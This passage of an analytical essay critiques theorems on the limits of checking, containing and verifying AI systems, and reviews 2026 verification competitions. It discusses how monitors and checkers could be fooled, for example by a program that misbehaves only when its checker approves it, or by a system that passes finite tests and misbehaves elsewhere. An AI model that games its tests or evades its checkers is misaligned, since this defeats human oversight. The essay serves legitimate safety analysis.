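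An earlier version of the paper, *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025), used "safe" for what is now called "accurate" and "AGI" for human-level reasoning. The old names described the properties less well and made the result sound more alarming than it is. For example, a system that gives a murderer correct instructions for making poison is "safe" in the old sense because it makes no false claims.

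### The construction of Gödel_program

The main proof is about a system, A, that checks whether programs are well-behaved, meaning that they finish on every input. A reads a program and answers "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know". Suppose for now that A always finishes and makes no random choices. Gödel_program takes no input and runs A on Gödel_program's own text. If A answers "well-behaved", Gödel_program loops forever. Otherwise, Gödel_program stops.

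A would be wrong if it answered "well-behaved". An accurate A must therefore give another answer, so Gödel_program stops and is therefore well-behaved. This makes "not well-behaved" wrong too, so A can only answer "don't know".

The construction closely resembles the program q in the halting proof, except that A is allowed to abstain. In this simple case nobody needs to trust A, because anyone can run Gödel_program and see it stop. Trust matters in the full version, which also covers systems that make random choices or sometimes run for ever. There, Gödel_program takes two inputs, a program P and a text T that is supposed to be a complete record of A running on P. It works as follows:

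1. If T is not a valid record of A running on P, output 0 and stop.
2. If T is valid and ends with the answer "well-behaved", run P on the inputs P and T, and output "Not" followed by whatever P outputs.
3. Otherwise, output 0 and stop.

This program has infinitely many inputs, so running it on some of them cannot show that it always finishes. The proof uses two lemmas instead.

The first lemma is that if A is accurate, then Gödel_program is well-behaved. Checking a finite record always finishes, even if A sometimes runs forever. The only step that might not finish is running P, and Gödel_program runs P only when A has judged P to be well-behaved. If A is accurate, such a P finishes on every input, so Gödel_program does too.

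The second lemma is that A can never answer "well-behaved" about Gödel_program. Suppose it did, and let T be the record of that run. Given its own text and T as inputs, Gödel_program would, by step 2, run itself on the same two inputs and put "Not" in front of the result. Its output would then have to equal itself with an extra "Not" in front, which is impossible.

The paper states the second lemma for every A, but the argument works only for an accurate A. If A wrongly approved every program, Gödel_program would keep running itself on the same inputs and never output anything, so there would be no contradiction. The theorem is still valid because its proof uses the lemma only for accurate systems.

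People who trust A assume it is accurate, so they can use the first lemma to prove that Gödel_program is well-behaved. By the second lemma, A can never give this answer, so it lacks human-level reasoning.

Current language models make false claims, so the theorem does not cover them. It could cover a model that answers "well-behaved" only when Lean accepts its proof that a program always finishes, and otherwise answers "don't know". This combined system is accurate if Lean never accepts a false claim about programs, as most mathematicians who use Lean assume. The theorem then applies literally, and its conclusion is much like what Gödel's theorem already implies for Lean.

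### Planning, graphs and probabilities

The same idea works for other tasks, such as planning. A planning problem has a starting state, a goal, and a program that gives the result of each possible move. To solve it, a system must find moves that lead to the goal or prove that none do. Any running program can be turned into such a problem by treating its successive configurations as the states, its steps as the moves and halting as the goal. Panigrahy and Sharan use a program that halts only if A answers that it doesn't halt. If A is accurate, the goal is unreachable, but A cannot give that answer. The reduction goes in the right direction, from halting to planning, but the result concerns planners that must handle every problem anyone could write. A company that plans delivery routes will never face a problem in which the map depends on the planner's own answer.

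The result about graphs is more interesting because it also applies to finite problems. The task is to decide whether a path leads from one point to another in a graph that a program describes. For any number T, there is a graph of size T on which an accurate, trusted system must answer "don't know" unless it runs for nearly T steps. People who trust the system have a short proof that no path exists. If T is 10³⁰, the system could in principle find the answer by exhaustive search, but the search would take far too long to be practical. The usual objection that real computers have finite memory, and so have a decidable halting problem, therefore does not apply to this result.

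Panigrahy and Sharan also replace accuracy with a weaker requirement that they call calibration. If a system answers "halts" with a probability above zero, the program's actual probability of halting must be within 0.25 of that figure, and the same goes for "does not halt". The difficult program repeatedly runs the system on the program's own text to estimate how often the answer is "halts". It loops for ever if the estimate is above one half and stops if the estimate is below.

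If the system answers "halts" 80 per cent of the time, the program almost always loops, so the system is badly wrong. If it answers "halts" 30 per cent of the time, the program halts at least 99 per cent of the time, and the system is wrong again. At exactly 50 per cent, the program rarely reaches a decision and so rarely halts. A calibrated system therefore never answers "halts", even though the program then halts with a probability of at least 99 per cent.

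The paper concludes that the system must always answer "don't know", which is slightly too strong because the margin of 0.25 would also let it answer "does not halt" up to about a quarter of the time. More importantly, this requirement is much stricter than ordinary calibration. We usually call weather forecasters calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which they predict a 70 per cent chance of rain, but this system has to be roughly right about every program. The theorem does not cover systems that are calibrated only on average.

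### What trust adds

Suppose an accurate system can solve every problem for which humans have a proof, and nobody trusts it. Then one person starts to assume that it is accurate. Oddly, the theorem implies that the system no longer has human-level reasoning, as the paper defines it, even though its code is the same and nobody has discovered anything.

This happens because a proof that starts from an unproved assumption counts as a provably correct solution. By that standard, someone who assumed a true conjecture without evidence could "provably" solve every problem whose solution follows from it. Trust based on years of testing is a far better premise than a lucky guess, but an AI system could also have access to the test results.

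However, the system makes a mistake if we let it assume that it is accurate. Given the simple Gödel_program again, it can now reason that because it is accurate, it will not answer "well-behaved", so Gödel_program will stop and is therefore well-behaved. But if the system gives that answer, Gödel_program loops forever, so the answer is wrong.

Martin Löb published a similar theorem about formal systems in 1955. If a system with enough arithmetic can prove "if this sentence is provable in the system, then it is true", it can already prove the sentence itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. This matters to AI safety researchers because an AI system might try to prove that a successor with the same methods of reasoning is reliable. A commenter in the forum discussion *Does Gödel’s incompleteness theorem apply to AGI safety?* wrote that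 most AI safety work on incompleteness concerns Löb's theorem. The commenter was unsure of the current state of this work but thought the problem was tractable.

If A is accurate, a *different* AI system can safely assume so and then prove that A's Gödel_program is well-behaved. The second system might even be a copy of A with the sentence "the original A is accurate" added to its instructions. Panigrahy and Sharan correctly note that if A is retrained to solve its own Gödel_program, the new version has a Gödel_program of its own. This does not restore a special advantage for humans, because another AI system that trusts the retrained version can solve the new problem as well as a person can.

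If the assumption of accuracy is false, the human advantage may disappear. An inaccurate A might answer "well-behaved" about the simple Gödel_program, which would then loop forever, while the people who trusted A had a "proof" that it would stop. They would be in the position of someone who trusted Frege's system before Russell found the contradiction. This would not be a counterexample to the theorem, which covers only accurate systems, but the people could not tell from their proof whether A was accurate.

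The same argument applies to a trustworthy person. Suppose Alice is a logician who never makes a false claim, and a machine displays the question "Will this machine ever stop?" The machine runs forever if Alice answers "yes" within an hour, and otherwise stops at the end of the hour. Her colleagues trust her, so they can prove that the machine will stop. Alice cannot answer "yes" within the hour, because doing so would make the answer false. She is accurate and trusted but cannot solve a problem that other humans can, so by the paper's standard she lacks human-level reasoning. Whiteley made a similar point with his sentence about Lucas.

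Panigrahy and Sharan write that they want to show only a separation, not that human reasoning is strictly superior. The theorem does separate a system from those, human or machine, who can reason about it from outside. It does not establish the kind of contrast between humans and machines that condition 7 describes.

They also distinguish their result from the arguments of Lucas and Penrose. The theorem's conditions include trust in the machine, which avoids Putnam's objection that nobody may know whether the machine is consistent. The theorem therefore does not apply to machines that nobody trusts. The result is much narrower than Lucas's conclusion but, unlike his, it is a theorem.

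Nobody seems to have published a reply to the paper. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge its main limitation, that looser definitions of the three properties might be achievable together and still be useful in practice. For example, a hospital might accept a diagnostic system that errs once in a million cases, and would not need it to solve puzzles about itself. The theorem implies nothing about how often an accurate system has to answer "don't know" to ordinary questions.

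They suggest, more speculatively, that once AI systems are general enough, it may not be far-fetched for a program to call the system that is judging it. This is plausible, since a lot of software already calls language models. An attacker could write a program that runs a company's checker and misbehaves only if the checker approves it. But an accurate checker would answer "don't know", and the company could refuse to run any program its checker had not approved.

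## Undecidability and checking whether an AI system is safe

If a company runs only the programs its checker approves, it matters which programs the checker can judge. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that no checker could reliably judge a superintelligence. Their proof about programs is valid, but their step from programs to superintelligence is much more doubtful.

### The proof about harmful programs

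The proof concerns a function, Harm(R, D), that must always finish and correctly determine whether running program R on input D would harm humans. Another function, Control(R, D), lets R run on D only if Harm determines that this would be harmless.

To show that nobody can write Harm, Alfonseca and colleagues describe a program called HaltHarm. It takes any program T and any input I, and has two steps:

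1. Run T on I.
2. Run HarmHumans, a routine that harms humans and takes a finite time.

They assume that step 1 is harmless, since T only calculates and has no contact with the outside world. If T halts on I, HaltHarm goes on to step 2 and harms people. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches step 2. We could therefore find out whether T halts on I by using Harm to check whether HaltHarm is harmful when given T and I. No program can solve the halting problem, so no program can do what Harm is supposed to do.

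The reduction is correct, but nothing in it depends on harm or intelligence. The same reduction shows that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether a star will be printed, and this doesn't imply that printing is uncontrollable. The result is that every checking method fails on some program and input. For any one program and input, one of the two programs that always answer "safe" or always answer "unsafe" is still correct. The Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, nevertheless reported that controlling a superintelligent AI would be "fundamentally impossible".

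### From every program to one machine

Alfonseca and colleagues connect the proof to superintelligence through their Assumption 2. Because a superintelligence and the world it acts in are arbitrarily complex, they assume that its program R can simulate any Turing machine and that its input D can contain whatever the simulation needs. They also assume that R's language includes at least one operation that harms humans.

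CSER replies that engineers want to verify a particular program, not an arbitrary one. That is true, but a question about one program can still be undecidable if it covers all the program's possible inputs. A universal Turing machine is a single program that runs whatever program its input describes. Deciding for every input whether it halts is as hard as the halting problem. So if a superintelligence runs any program it receives and then acts on the result, no checker can predict for every input whether it will do harm.

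Before switching the machine on, however, an engineer wants to know whether *any* input would make it do harm. If the machine runs every program it receives, and those programs can call HarmHumans, the answer is yes, because an input can consist of only that call. If the machine runs the programs where they cannot reach HarmHumans, it doesn't matter whether they halt. Web browsers work this way. A browser runs whatever scripts a website sends, and its developers block the scripts' access to the user's files instead of trying to predict what each script will calculate. Attackers do find holes in browsers, but each hole is a mistake in one particular program, and the developers can fix it.

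CSER also suggests that engineers could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. That would now seriously limit AI agents, which routinely write and run new code. Isolating the code, as browsers do, would limit them much less.

CSER goes too far in claiming that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. A program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem is easy to write, but mathematicians took centuries to settle whether it would ever find one.

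### Stopping a harmful action without predicting it

Control has to decide before R starts, but a guard that monitors R while it runs can wait. Given HaltHarm, the program used in the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues, the guard can let T run indefinitely and block the call to HarmHumans if HaltHarm ever makes it. This prevents the harm without determining whether T halts. It does not contradict the theorem, because the guard doesn't predict whether R will call HarmHumans. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that the containment problem is "incomputable", but that is true only if containment requires a prediction.

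Iyad Rahwan, one of the paper's co-authors, also warns in the press release that if a containment algorithm does not finish, nobody can tell whether it is still analysing the threat or has already stopped the AI. He thinks this makes the algorithm unusable. But the operators can keep the AI switched off until the check is complete, and treat no answer within, say, a week as a refusal.

The guard must recognise a harmful action in time to stop it. This is easy if the action is calling a routine named HarmHumans, but much harder if it is sending an email.

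### Whether checkable programs are too limited

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the objection that engineers can design programs to be checkable. They grant that formal verification (mathematically proving that a program has a stated property) works for "highly restricted classes of programs and inputs", such as those used in train scheduling. But they argue that a superintelligence would use a Turing-complete programming language (one that can express any program), have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. They think it could not solve the problems we would want it to solve, such as epidemics and climate change, under the restrictions that verification needs.

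Programmers can prove that software written in a general-purpose language meets its specification. In 2009 a team in Australia did this for seL4, the core of an operating system, which consists of about 8,700 lines of C, the language programmers use for most operating systems. A proof can also cover unlimited inputs. For example, a programmer can prove that a sorting routine works on every possible list.

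The objection is much stronger as a point about how much work verification takes. The seL4 proof ran to about 200,000 lines, more than twenty for each line of C, and the team had designed the system with the proof in mind. Nobody designs the inside of a neural network this way, because training sets its parameters automatically. It may be impossible to build a superintelligence from parts that people can verify, but this does not follow from computability theory.

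Alfonseca and colleagues also compare a superintelligence to a "busy beaver", the Turing machine that leaves the most symbols on its tape among all halting machines with a given number of states. They note that about 40 machines with only five states had resisted analysis, and infer that a system with vastly more states must be harder to judge. An online collaboration has since determined which five-state machines halt, and a computer checked the proof in 2024. More importantly, size is a poor guide to difficulty. The five-state machines include every possible set of rules, however chaotic, whereas programmers try to write code they can understand. The comparison is stronger for neural networks, which are much less orderly than ordinary software.

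### Systems that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They propose that developers instead start with a few components that provably have the desired property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it. Every system built this way has the property. For example, one layer of an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations, so it always finishes. Stacking layers preserves this property, so a network with any number of layers always finishes too.

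To define alignment, Melo and colleagues assume a judge function that takes an input and an output and either accepts or rejects the output. If a model always finishes and its inputs are L bits long, we could in principle check it by trying all 2^L inputs. They suggest the more practical method of running the judge on each output as the model produces it. A filter then replaces any rejected output with a standard one that the judge accepts. This ensures that the system releases only accepted outputs, without anyone having to analyse the model.

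The filter cannot judge an output that never arrives, which is why they want every system to halt. A language model that always finishes can still be part of an agent that calls it again and again for ever. One of their solutions is a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. Another is to give the system the utility function

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t),

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that grows with the running time t. The counter guarantees that the system halts, but the utility function does not. It only makes stopping attractive to a system that really pursues this function, and whether an AI system pursues the objective it was given is the question that Melo and colleagues set out to settle.

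Requiring programs to halt on every input also does not make alignment decidable if the inputs can have any length. Given any program a, we can write a new program that takes a number n, runs a for n steps, and outputs something harmful if a has halted by then and something harmless otherwise. The new program halts on every input, and all its outputs are harmless if and only if a never halts. A checker that could decide whether any always-halting program is harmless would therefore solve the halting problem. Melo and colleagues avoid this difficulty for neural networks by assuming inputs of a fixed size, but the title of their paper leaves out that condition.

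They acknowledge that guaranteeing a system will halt makes its alignment decidable but does not make it aligned. Halting can also be unsafe. For instance, an autopilot should not shut down in mid-flight because its counter has run out.

### Finite machines

For a real computer with b bits of memory and no further input, halting is decidable, because a larger machine can run it for 2^b steps, one for each possible configuration. The larger machine needs only about twice as much memory, to hold a copy of the first machine's memory and a counter that goes up to 2^b. The problem is time. At 10¹⁸ steps a second, counting to 2^b would take:

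| Bits of memory (b) | Configurations (2^b) | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 2 weeks |
| 128 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 11 trillion years |
| 300 | 2.0 × 10⁹⁰ | 6 × 10⁶⁴ years |

Melo and colleagues suggest designing systems so that a check has to cover about 2^80 states rather than, say, 2^1,000,000. But 80 bits of memory, which can take 2^80 states, hold only ten letters of text, so checking every configuration is infeasible for almost all real programs.

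A structured proof avoids this enumeration. Chess has roughly 10⁴⁴ positions, but we don't need to examine them to know that a bishop on a white square will never reach a black one. A single diagonal move cannot change the colour of the bishop's square, so no sequence of moves can either. Colour is an invariant, like those in the impossibility proofs about dominoes and the quintic, but here it shows that something bad cannot happen.

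The same method works for software. Suppose a medical pump records the total dose it has delivered, starting from 0, and accepts a request for r more units only if total + r is at most 10. If both numbers have 64 bits, there are 2¹²⁸ combinations, but the proof that the total never exceeds 10 has only two short parts. The total is at most 10 at the start, and it remains at most 10 after any request the pump accepts, because the pump checks the sum first.

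This proof is about ideal whole numbers, but on a real computer a 64-bit number that goes past 2⁶⁴ − 1 starts again from 0. If the total is 5 and someone requests 2⁶⁴ − 1 units, the computed sum is 4, so the pump accepts the request and tries to deliver an enormous dose. The programmer can prevent this by testing whether r is at most 10 − total. Since the total is never above 10, this subtraction cannot go below zero, and the proof is then valid for the real machine. CSER has such choices in mind when it recommends writing code that is easier to verify.

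### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) objects that restricting AI to finite machines that halt only moves the difficulty elsewhere. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search can check one fixed finite system. But a system that modifies itself might turn into many other finite systems, and Gumbau Mezquita wants a guarantee that covers all of them. The paper uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 to argue that such a guarantee is impossible.

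Some statements are true of every finite collection but not of every infinite one. For example, a finite line of people has a last person, but the whole numbers have no last member. Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can decide, for every statement in first-order logic, whether it is true of all finite collections. First-order logic is the standard language for describing the members of a collection and the relations between them.

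The proof is another reduction from the halting problem. For any program, we can write a statement describing a grid that records its complete run. Each row shows the memory at one moment and follows from the previous row by the program's rules, and the last row shows that the program has stopped. A finite grid fits this description exactly when the program halts, so "no such grid exists" is true of all finite collections exactly when the program never halts.

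Like the halting theorem, Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out only a method that works for every statement. A particular statement about all finite collections can have a very short proof, as the one about the line of people does. The proof about the corrected pump also works as well for 64,000-bit numbers as for 64-bit ones. So a guarantee can cover systems of every size if the design is suitable. If the system's memory has an upper limit, the system can turn into only finitely many others, and Trakhtenbrot's theorem does not apply.

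Gumbau Mezquita also argues that checking even a single finite system can take far too long. Such checks are in general PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but perhaps an enormous amount of time. This is closer to what engineers struggle with than undecidability is. But the result concerns the worst case, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that many specifications are easier to check. Gumbau Mezquita also claims that the hardest checks must take exponential time if P ≠ PSPACE, as is widely believed. That conjecture implies only that they cannot all take polynomial time, and many rates of growth lie between polynomial and exponential.

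### Systems that modify themselves

Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as an update rule that turns each program into its next version. The rule must meet certain conditions, one of which is that it turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Gumbau Mezquita then uses Rice's theorem to prove that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the update leaves its safety status unchanged. Landry had made a similar claim about self-modifying AI without a proof.

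Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even if we know the present version is safe, no algorithm can tell us whether the next one will be. An example in the paper shows that this does not follow. In the example, a program is safe if it finishes on every input, and the update makes every program run for ever on all inputs except 0. If the present version is safe, the next one is certain to be unsafe, so an algorithm can always answer "no" and be right. The undecidable question in this example is whether the *present* version is safe.

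The conclusion is correct for some other updates. Suppose a program is safe if it answers question 0 harmlessly, and the update makes it answer question 0 the way it used to answer question 1. Knowing that the old answer to question 0 was harmless then doesn't help, and no algorithm can predict the new answer for every program.

More broadly, the paper claims that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. A simple counterexample is a program that prints its version number and whose updates only increase that number by one. It changes forever, but we can easily prove that it will only ever print a number. A more useful system could be designed to install a new version only after a checker accepts a proof that the version is safe. If the original version is safe and no update can alter the checker, every later version is safe too.

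Gumbau Mezquita discusses designs of this kind and grants that the theorem does not apply if the permitted updates are restricted enough. The system then has to reject improvements whose safety it cannot prove. The resulting loss might be small or ruinous, and the theorem does not help us estimate it.

According to the paper, having one AI system supervise another does not help, because a supervisor must be as general as the system it supervises and so needs a supervisor of its own. But a supervisor that only checks proofs can be less general than the system that finds them, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Lean's proof checker is a small program with no general intelligence, and it can check proofs that no human or simple program could have found.

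Gumbau Mezquita's simplest result, which is more relevant to current practice, is that for any finite set of tests, some system passes them all and misbehaves everywhere else. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and cut pollution only during it. Testing a limited sample of a system's behaviour cannot rule out such a trick, but examining the code as well sometimes can.

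### Checkers that may answer "don't know"

A checker is sound if it never approves an unsafe program, and complete if it approves every safe one. The theorem about Harm rules out a checker that is sound, complete and always finishes. A checker that approves nothing is sound and always finishes. A slightly better one approves a program if its code contains no call to HarmHumans and no way to run other code. This checker answers "don't know" about HaltHarm even if T never halts, but HaltHarm has little practical use. A sound checker's value depends on how many useful programs it can approve, which undecidability theorems don't determine.

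A similar method can check neural networks. Take a tiny network that receives a number x between 0 and 1, computes two intermediate values that both equal x, and outputs their difference. The output is always 0, and we want to prove that it never exceeds 0.5. A simple checker tracks only the range of each value. Because each intermediate value is between 0 and 1, it can establish only that the difference is between −1 and 1, so it returns "don't know".

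The checker can do better by splitting the input range in half. If x is between 0 and 0.5, so are both intermediate values, and their difference is at most 0.5. The same reasoning works if x is between 0.5 and 1. The two cases cover every input, so the checker has proved the property. The best current tools combine more precise ranges with splitting. But each split can double the number of cases, so the computation needed grows quickly for large networks.

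### What verification tools can do in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 tools on problems from aviation, image recognition, power grids and other fields. A tool gains 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets none for answering "unknown" and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94 per cent), proving the required property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

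The networks varied greatly in size:

| Network | Parameters | Input values |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers for small images | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| VGG-16, for photographs | 138 million | 150,528 |

The largest language models have thousands of times as many parameters as VGG-16. Even the figure for VGG-16 slightly overstates what verifiers can handle, because some of its 18 problems let only a single pixel change. The vision transformers use the same basic architecture as language models, but the developers of α,β-CROWN, who proposed these problems, made the networks shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. These networks classify only about 60 per cent of their images correctly.

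Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One network in the competition classifies 84 per cent of a standard set of small images correctly, whereas the best ordinary networks classify more than 99 per cent correctly. For 66 per cent of the images, a tool could prove that the answer is right and stays the same if every colour value changes by up to 2 parts in 255. If the permitted change is 8 parts in 255, a similar network classifies only 57 per cent correctly, and a tool could give the same kind of proof for 35 per cent.

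The tools themselves have bugs. The organisers marked 94 answers from one of the better tools, NeuralSAT, as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. They hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that other software can check. Many tools also treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but real networks round their results, so a proof may not hold for the network as it runs.

Vibecheck, the tool in second place, settled 3,108 problems with no answers marked wrong. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. AI can therefore already write very good verification software, though nobody has verified that software.

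Verification of ordinary programs is a much older field. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C Java and SV LIB* (2026) reports on the 15th annual competition for tools that check C and Java code, the largest comparison yet. These tools can also check AI-written programs, because they don't depend on who wrote the code. Proofs like the one for seL4 used to require years of expert work, but AI models now write Lean proofs that are millions of lines long. If they become equally good at proofs about software, a company could require its AI agents to supply a proof with every program they write, though someone would still have to check that the proof was about the right property.

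### Saying what counts as harm

Alfonseca and colleagues define harm in their theorem as whatever HarmHumans does. Real computers send messages and operate machines. They have no HarmHumans instruction, and the same output may be harmless one day and lethal the next. Melo and colleagues assume that someone has already written a judge function, and they call this the main practical difficulty of their method.

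A formal specification has to replace "harm" with something a program can check, and the replacement may not match what we mean by harm. In the faulty version of the medical pump, the *recorded* total never goes above 10, even when the pump tries to deliver an enormous dose. A proof that the recorded total never exceeds 10 would be correct but would not protect the patient.

The sentence classifier in the 2026 competition has a similar problem. One version detects whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot, so that a chatbot can answer honestly. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers generated rephrasings of a question and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. A tool then tries to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. But a user's phrasing may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover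 the language model.

Harm can also depend on facts that no computer has. Alfonseca and colleagues give their Harm function the entire state of the world as an input, which no sensor could supply. Suppose an AI system controlling a factory is about to open a valve that fills a tank. A checker with unlimited computing power could work out what the program will do next, but it could not tell whether opening the valve is safe without knowing whether someone is inside the tank.

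## Worst-case proofs about learning and hallucination

A question about an AI system can be decidable and still take far too long to answer. Several recent arguments about what AI can learn rely on limits of this kind. Most concern the worst case, meaning the hardest problem in a class, which may be unlike the problems people meet in practice.

Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. A class of problems is hard in the worst case if no efficient algorithm solves every problem in it. To find out whether the hard problems matter to a particular user, we also need a probability distribution that describes how likely the user is to meet each problem.

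An example is the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given target. A list of 100 numbers has more than 10³⁰ possible selections, and nobody knows a method that is efficient for every list. But some lists are easy, such as 2, 3, 7, 15 and 31 with a target of 25. The 31 is too big. We need the 15, because the smaller numbers add up to only 12. That leaves 10, so we need the 7, and the remaining 3 is on the list. This method works whenever each number is greater than the sum of all the smaller ones, and it takes at most one step per number.

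In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman based a cipher on subset sum. They started from lists that made the problem easy and disguised them to look arbitrary. Adi Shamir broke the cipher in 1982 by exploiting the structure that remained. The worst-case hardness of subset sum gave no protection, because the cipher never used the worst cases.

Even the hardness of subset sum is an assumption. The problem is NP-complete, so an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every yes-or-no problem whose "yes" answers have short, easily checked proofs. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, but this conjecture, P ≠ NP, is unproved. Most claims of worst-case hardness depend on it or on a stronger assumption.

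### Learning to behave like a human

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that nobody can feasibly create human-like AI by learning from data. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw error-free examples from a distribution D, and each example pairs a situation s, written as n bits, with something a human might do in that situation. The task is to find a program of at most K bits for an algorithm A that chooses human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance:

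Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ contains those that humans might display in situation s, and Pr is the probability when s is drawn from D. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, random guessing succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and a score of 1.1 per cent might be enough. The margin ε(n) and the learning method's probability of success may both shrink as situations get longer, but each no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n, so the method may fail on most attempts.

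Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that human thought is a form of computation, and therefore that a suitable program exists. They let Ingenia use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. They still prove that no efficient method solves the problem, a result they call the Ingenia Theorem.

The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, whose hardness follows from a 2022 proof by Shuichi Hirahara. In this problem we can draw pairs (x, y) from a distribution, where x has n bits and y has one. We know in advance that either some efficient program of at most k bits always predicts y from x, or no program of that size does noticeably better than guessing. We have to find out which. The reduction works as follows:

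1. Suppose that an efficient method M solves Ingenia's problem.
2. Give M the pairs (x, y) as if x were a situation and y were the human response to it, with K equal to k.
3. Run M many times, and test each program it produces on fresh pairs.
4. If the best program is right noticeably more than half the time, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does better than guessing.

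If a perfect program exists, each run of M has a reasonable chance of finding one that beats guessing. Even if only 1 run in 100 succeeds, the probability that a thousand runs all fail is about 1 in 23,000. If no program beats guessing, M cannot produce one, and the tests will show this. So M would give an efficient algorithm for Perfect-vs-Chance, which is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. The theorem therefore assumes that no efficient algorithm, even one that makes random choices, can solve such problems.

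Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind". They call current AI systems "decoys" that seem human only in undemanding tests.

### Which data the proof allows

The reduction goes in the right direction, but step 2 treats arbitrary pairs of bit strings as human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies this as the central flaw. The proof rules out a method that works for every distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, but human behaviour is one particular distribution with a great deal of structure. Human chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. As for condition 3, nobody has shown that the learning problems the reduction constructs from hard problems are problems of learning human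 behaviour.

Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would imply that no one can feasibly train a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, yet neural networks have done this successfully since 2012. The proof would apply equally well to the trivial task of learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint.

If the data can come from any such distribution, the theorem is about learning in general. As Guerzhoy notes, researchers have known well since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn from examples. Cryptographers try to design ciphers with this property.

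The theorem could not hold for human behaviour alone. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some program behaves like a human, so a method that ignores the data and prints that program would "learn" human behaviour very quickly. Ingenia can't use this method because she doesn't know the program. A theorem about the difficulty she faces would therefore have to cover only methods that do not already contain the answer, and nobody has proved one.

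Van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. But Guerzhoy considers a defence, which he finds implied in their paper and in a post by van Rooij, that the proof uses only distributions a computer can sample efficiently. He answers that this restriction excludes too little, because a computer can also efficiently produce strings that no human would write.

Another possible repair relies on people's ability to carry out complicated algorithms with pen and paper. Records of human behaviour would therefore include encrypted messages, which nobody can feasibly learn to predict. Guerzhoy replies that if the records include the intermediate steps people write down, the learning problem may become much easier. If the records leave out a secret key, the problem is no longer natural. Another human could not predict the message without the key either, so failing to predict it does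 not make an AI system less human-like.

A successful repair would also have to deal with the assumptions built into learning methods. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. But some methods suit particular kinds of data very well, as convolutional neural networks suit natural images. The blogger segyges observes in *counting arguments and ai* that averages over all possible problems would matter only if people picked their problems at random from that collection. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved it impossible to find a method that suits human behaviour.

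A model can also be useful without reproducing the process that generated its data. Fortnow explains in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* that models often learn from data whose source is more complex than the distributions they can represent, and that they manage this complexity by using probabilities.

Van Rooij and colleagues claim that existing AI systems fail to meet even the very low standard in their theorem. This is hard to believe. There are more than 10¹⁴¹ strings of 100 letters, and hardly any are replies a human would give to a question, so the chance level is practically zero. A language model that gives a plausible human reply to half of all ordinary questions beats chance by almost 50 percentage points.

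They also say that AI systems will always be wrong in exponentially many situations. That may well be true, but there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible situations that can be described in 1,000 bits, and a system can be wrong in exponentially many of them while still being right in nearly all those that arise.

The warning about decoys is sensible for psychologists who want to replace human participants with AI models. But careful experiments already support it, and the theorem adds nothing to that support. A system can also surpass people without resembling them, so even a correct proof about human-likeness would not have ruled out the mathematical results of 2026.

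### Safe policies and random draws

Similar problems affect some arguments about safety. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) offers five "pillars of impossibility" for AI alignment, the first of which is geometric. A policy is a rule for turning inputs into outputs. The parameters of a neural network that implements a policy are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. Yao claims that the robustly safe policies have measure zero in this space. A set of measure zero has no volume, just as a line across a square has no area. A dart thrown at random at the square has zero probability of landing exactly on the line.

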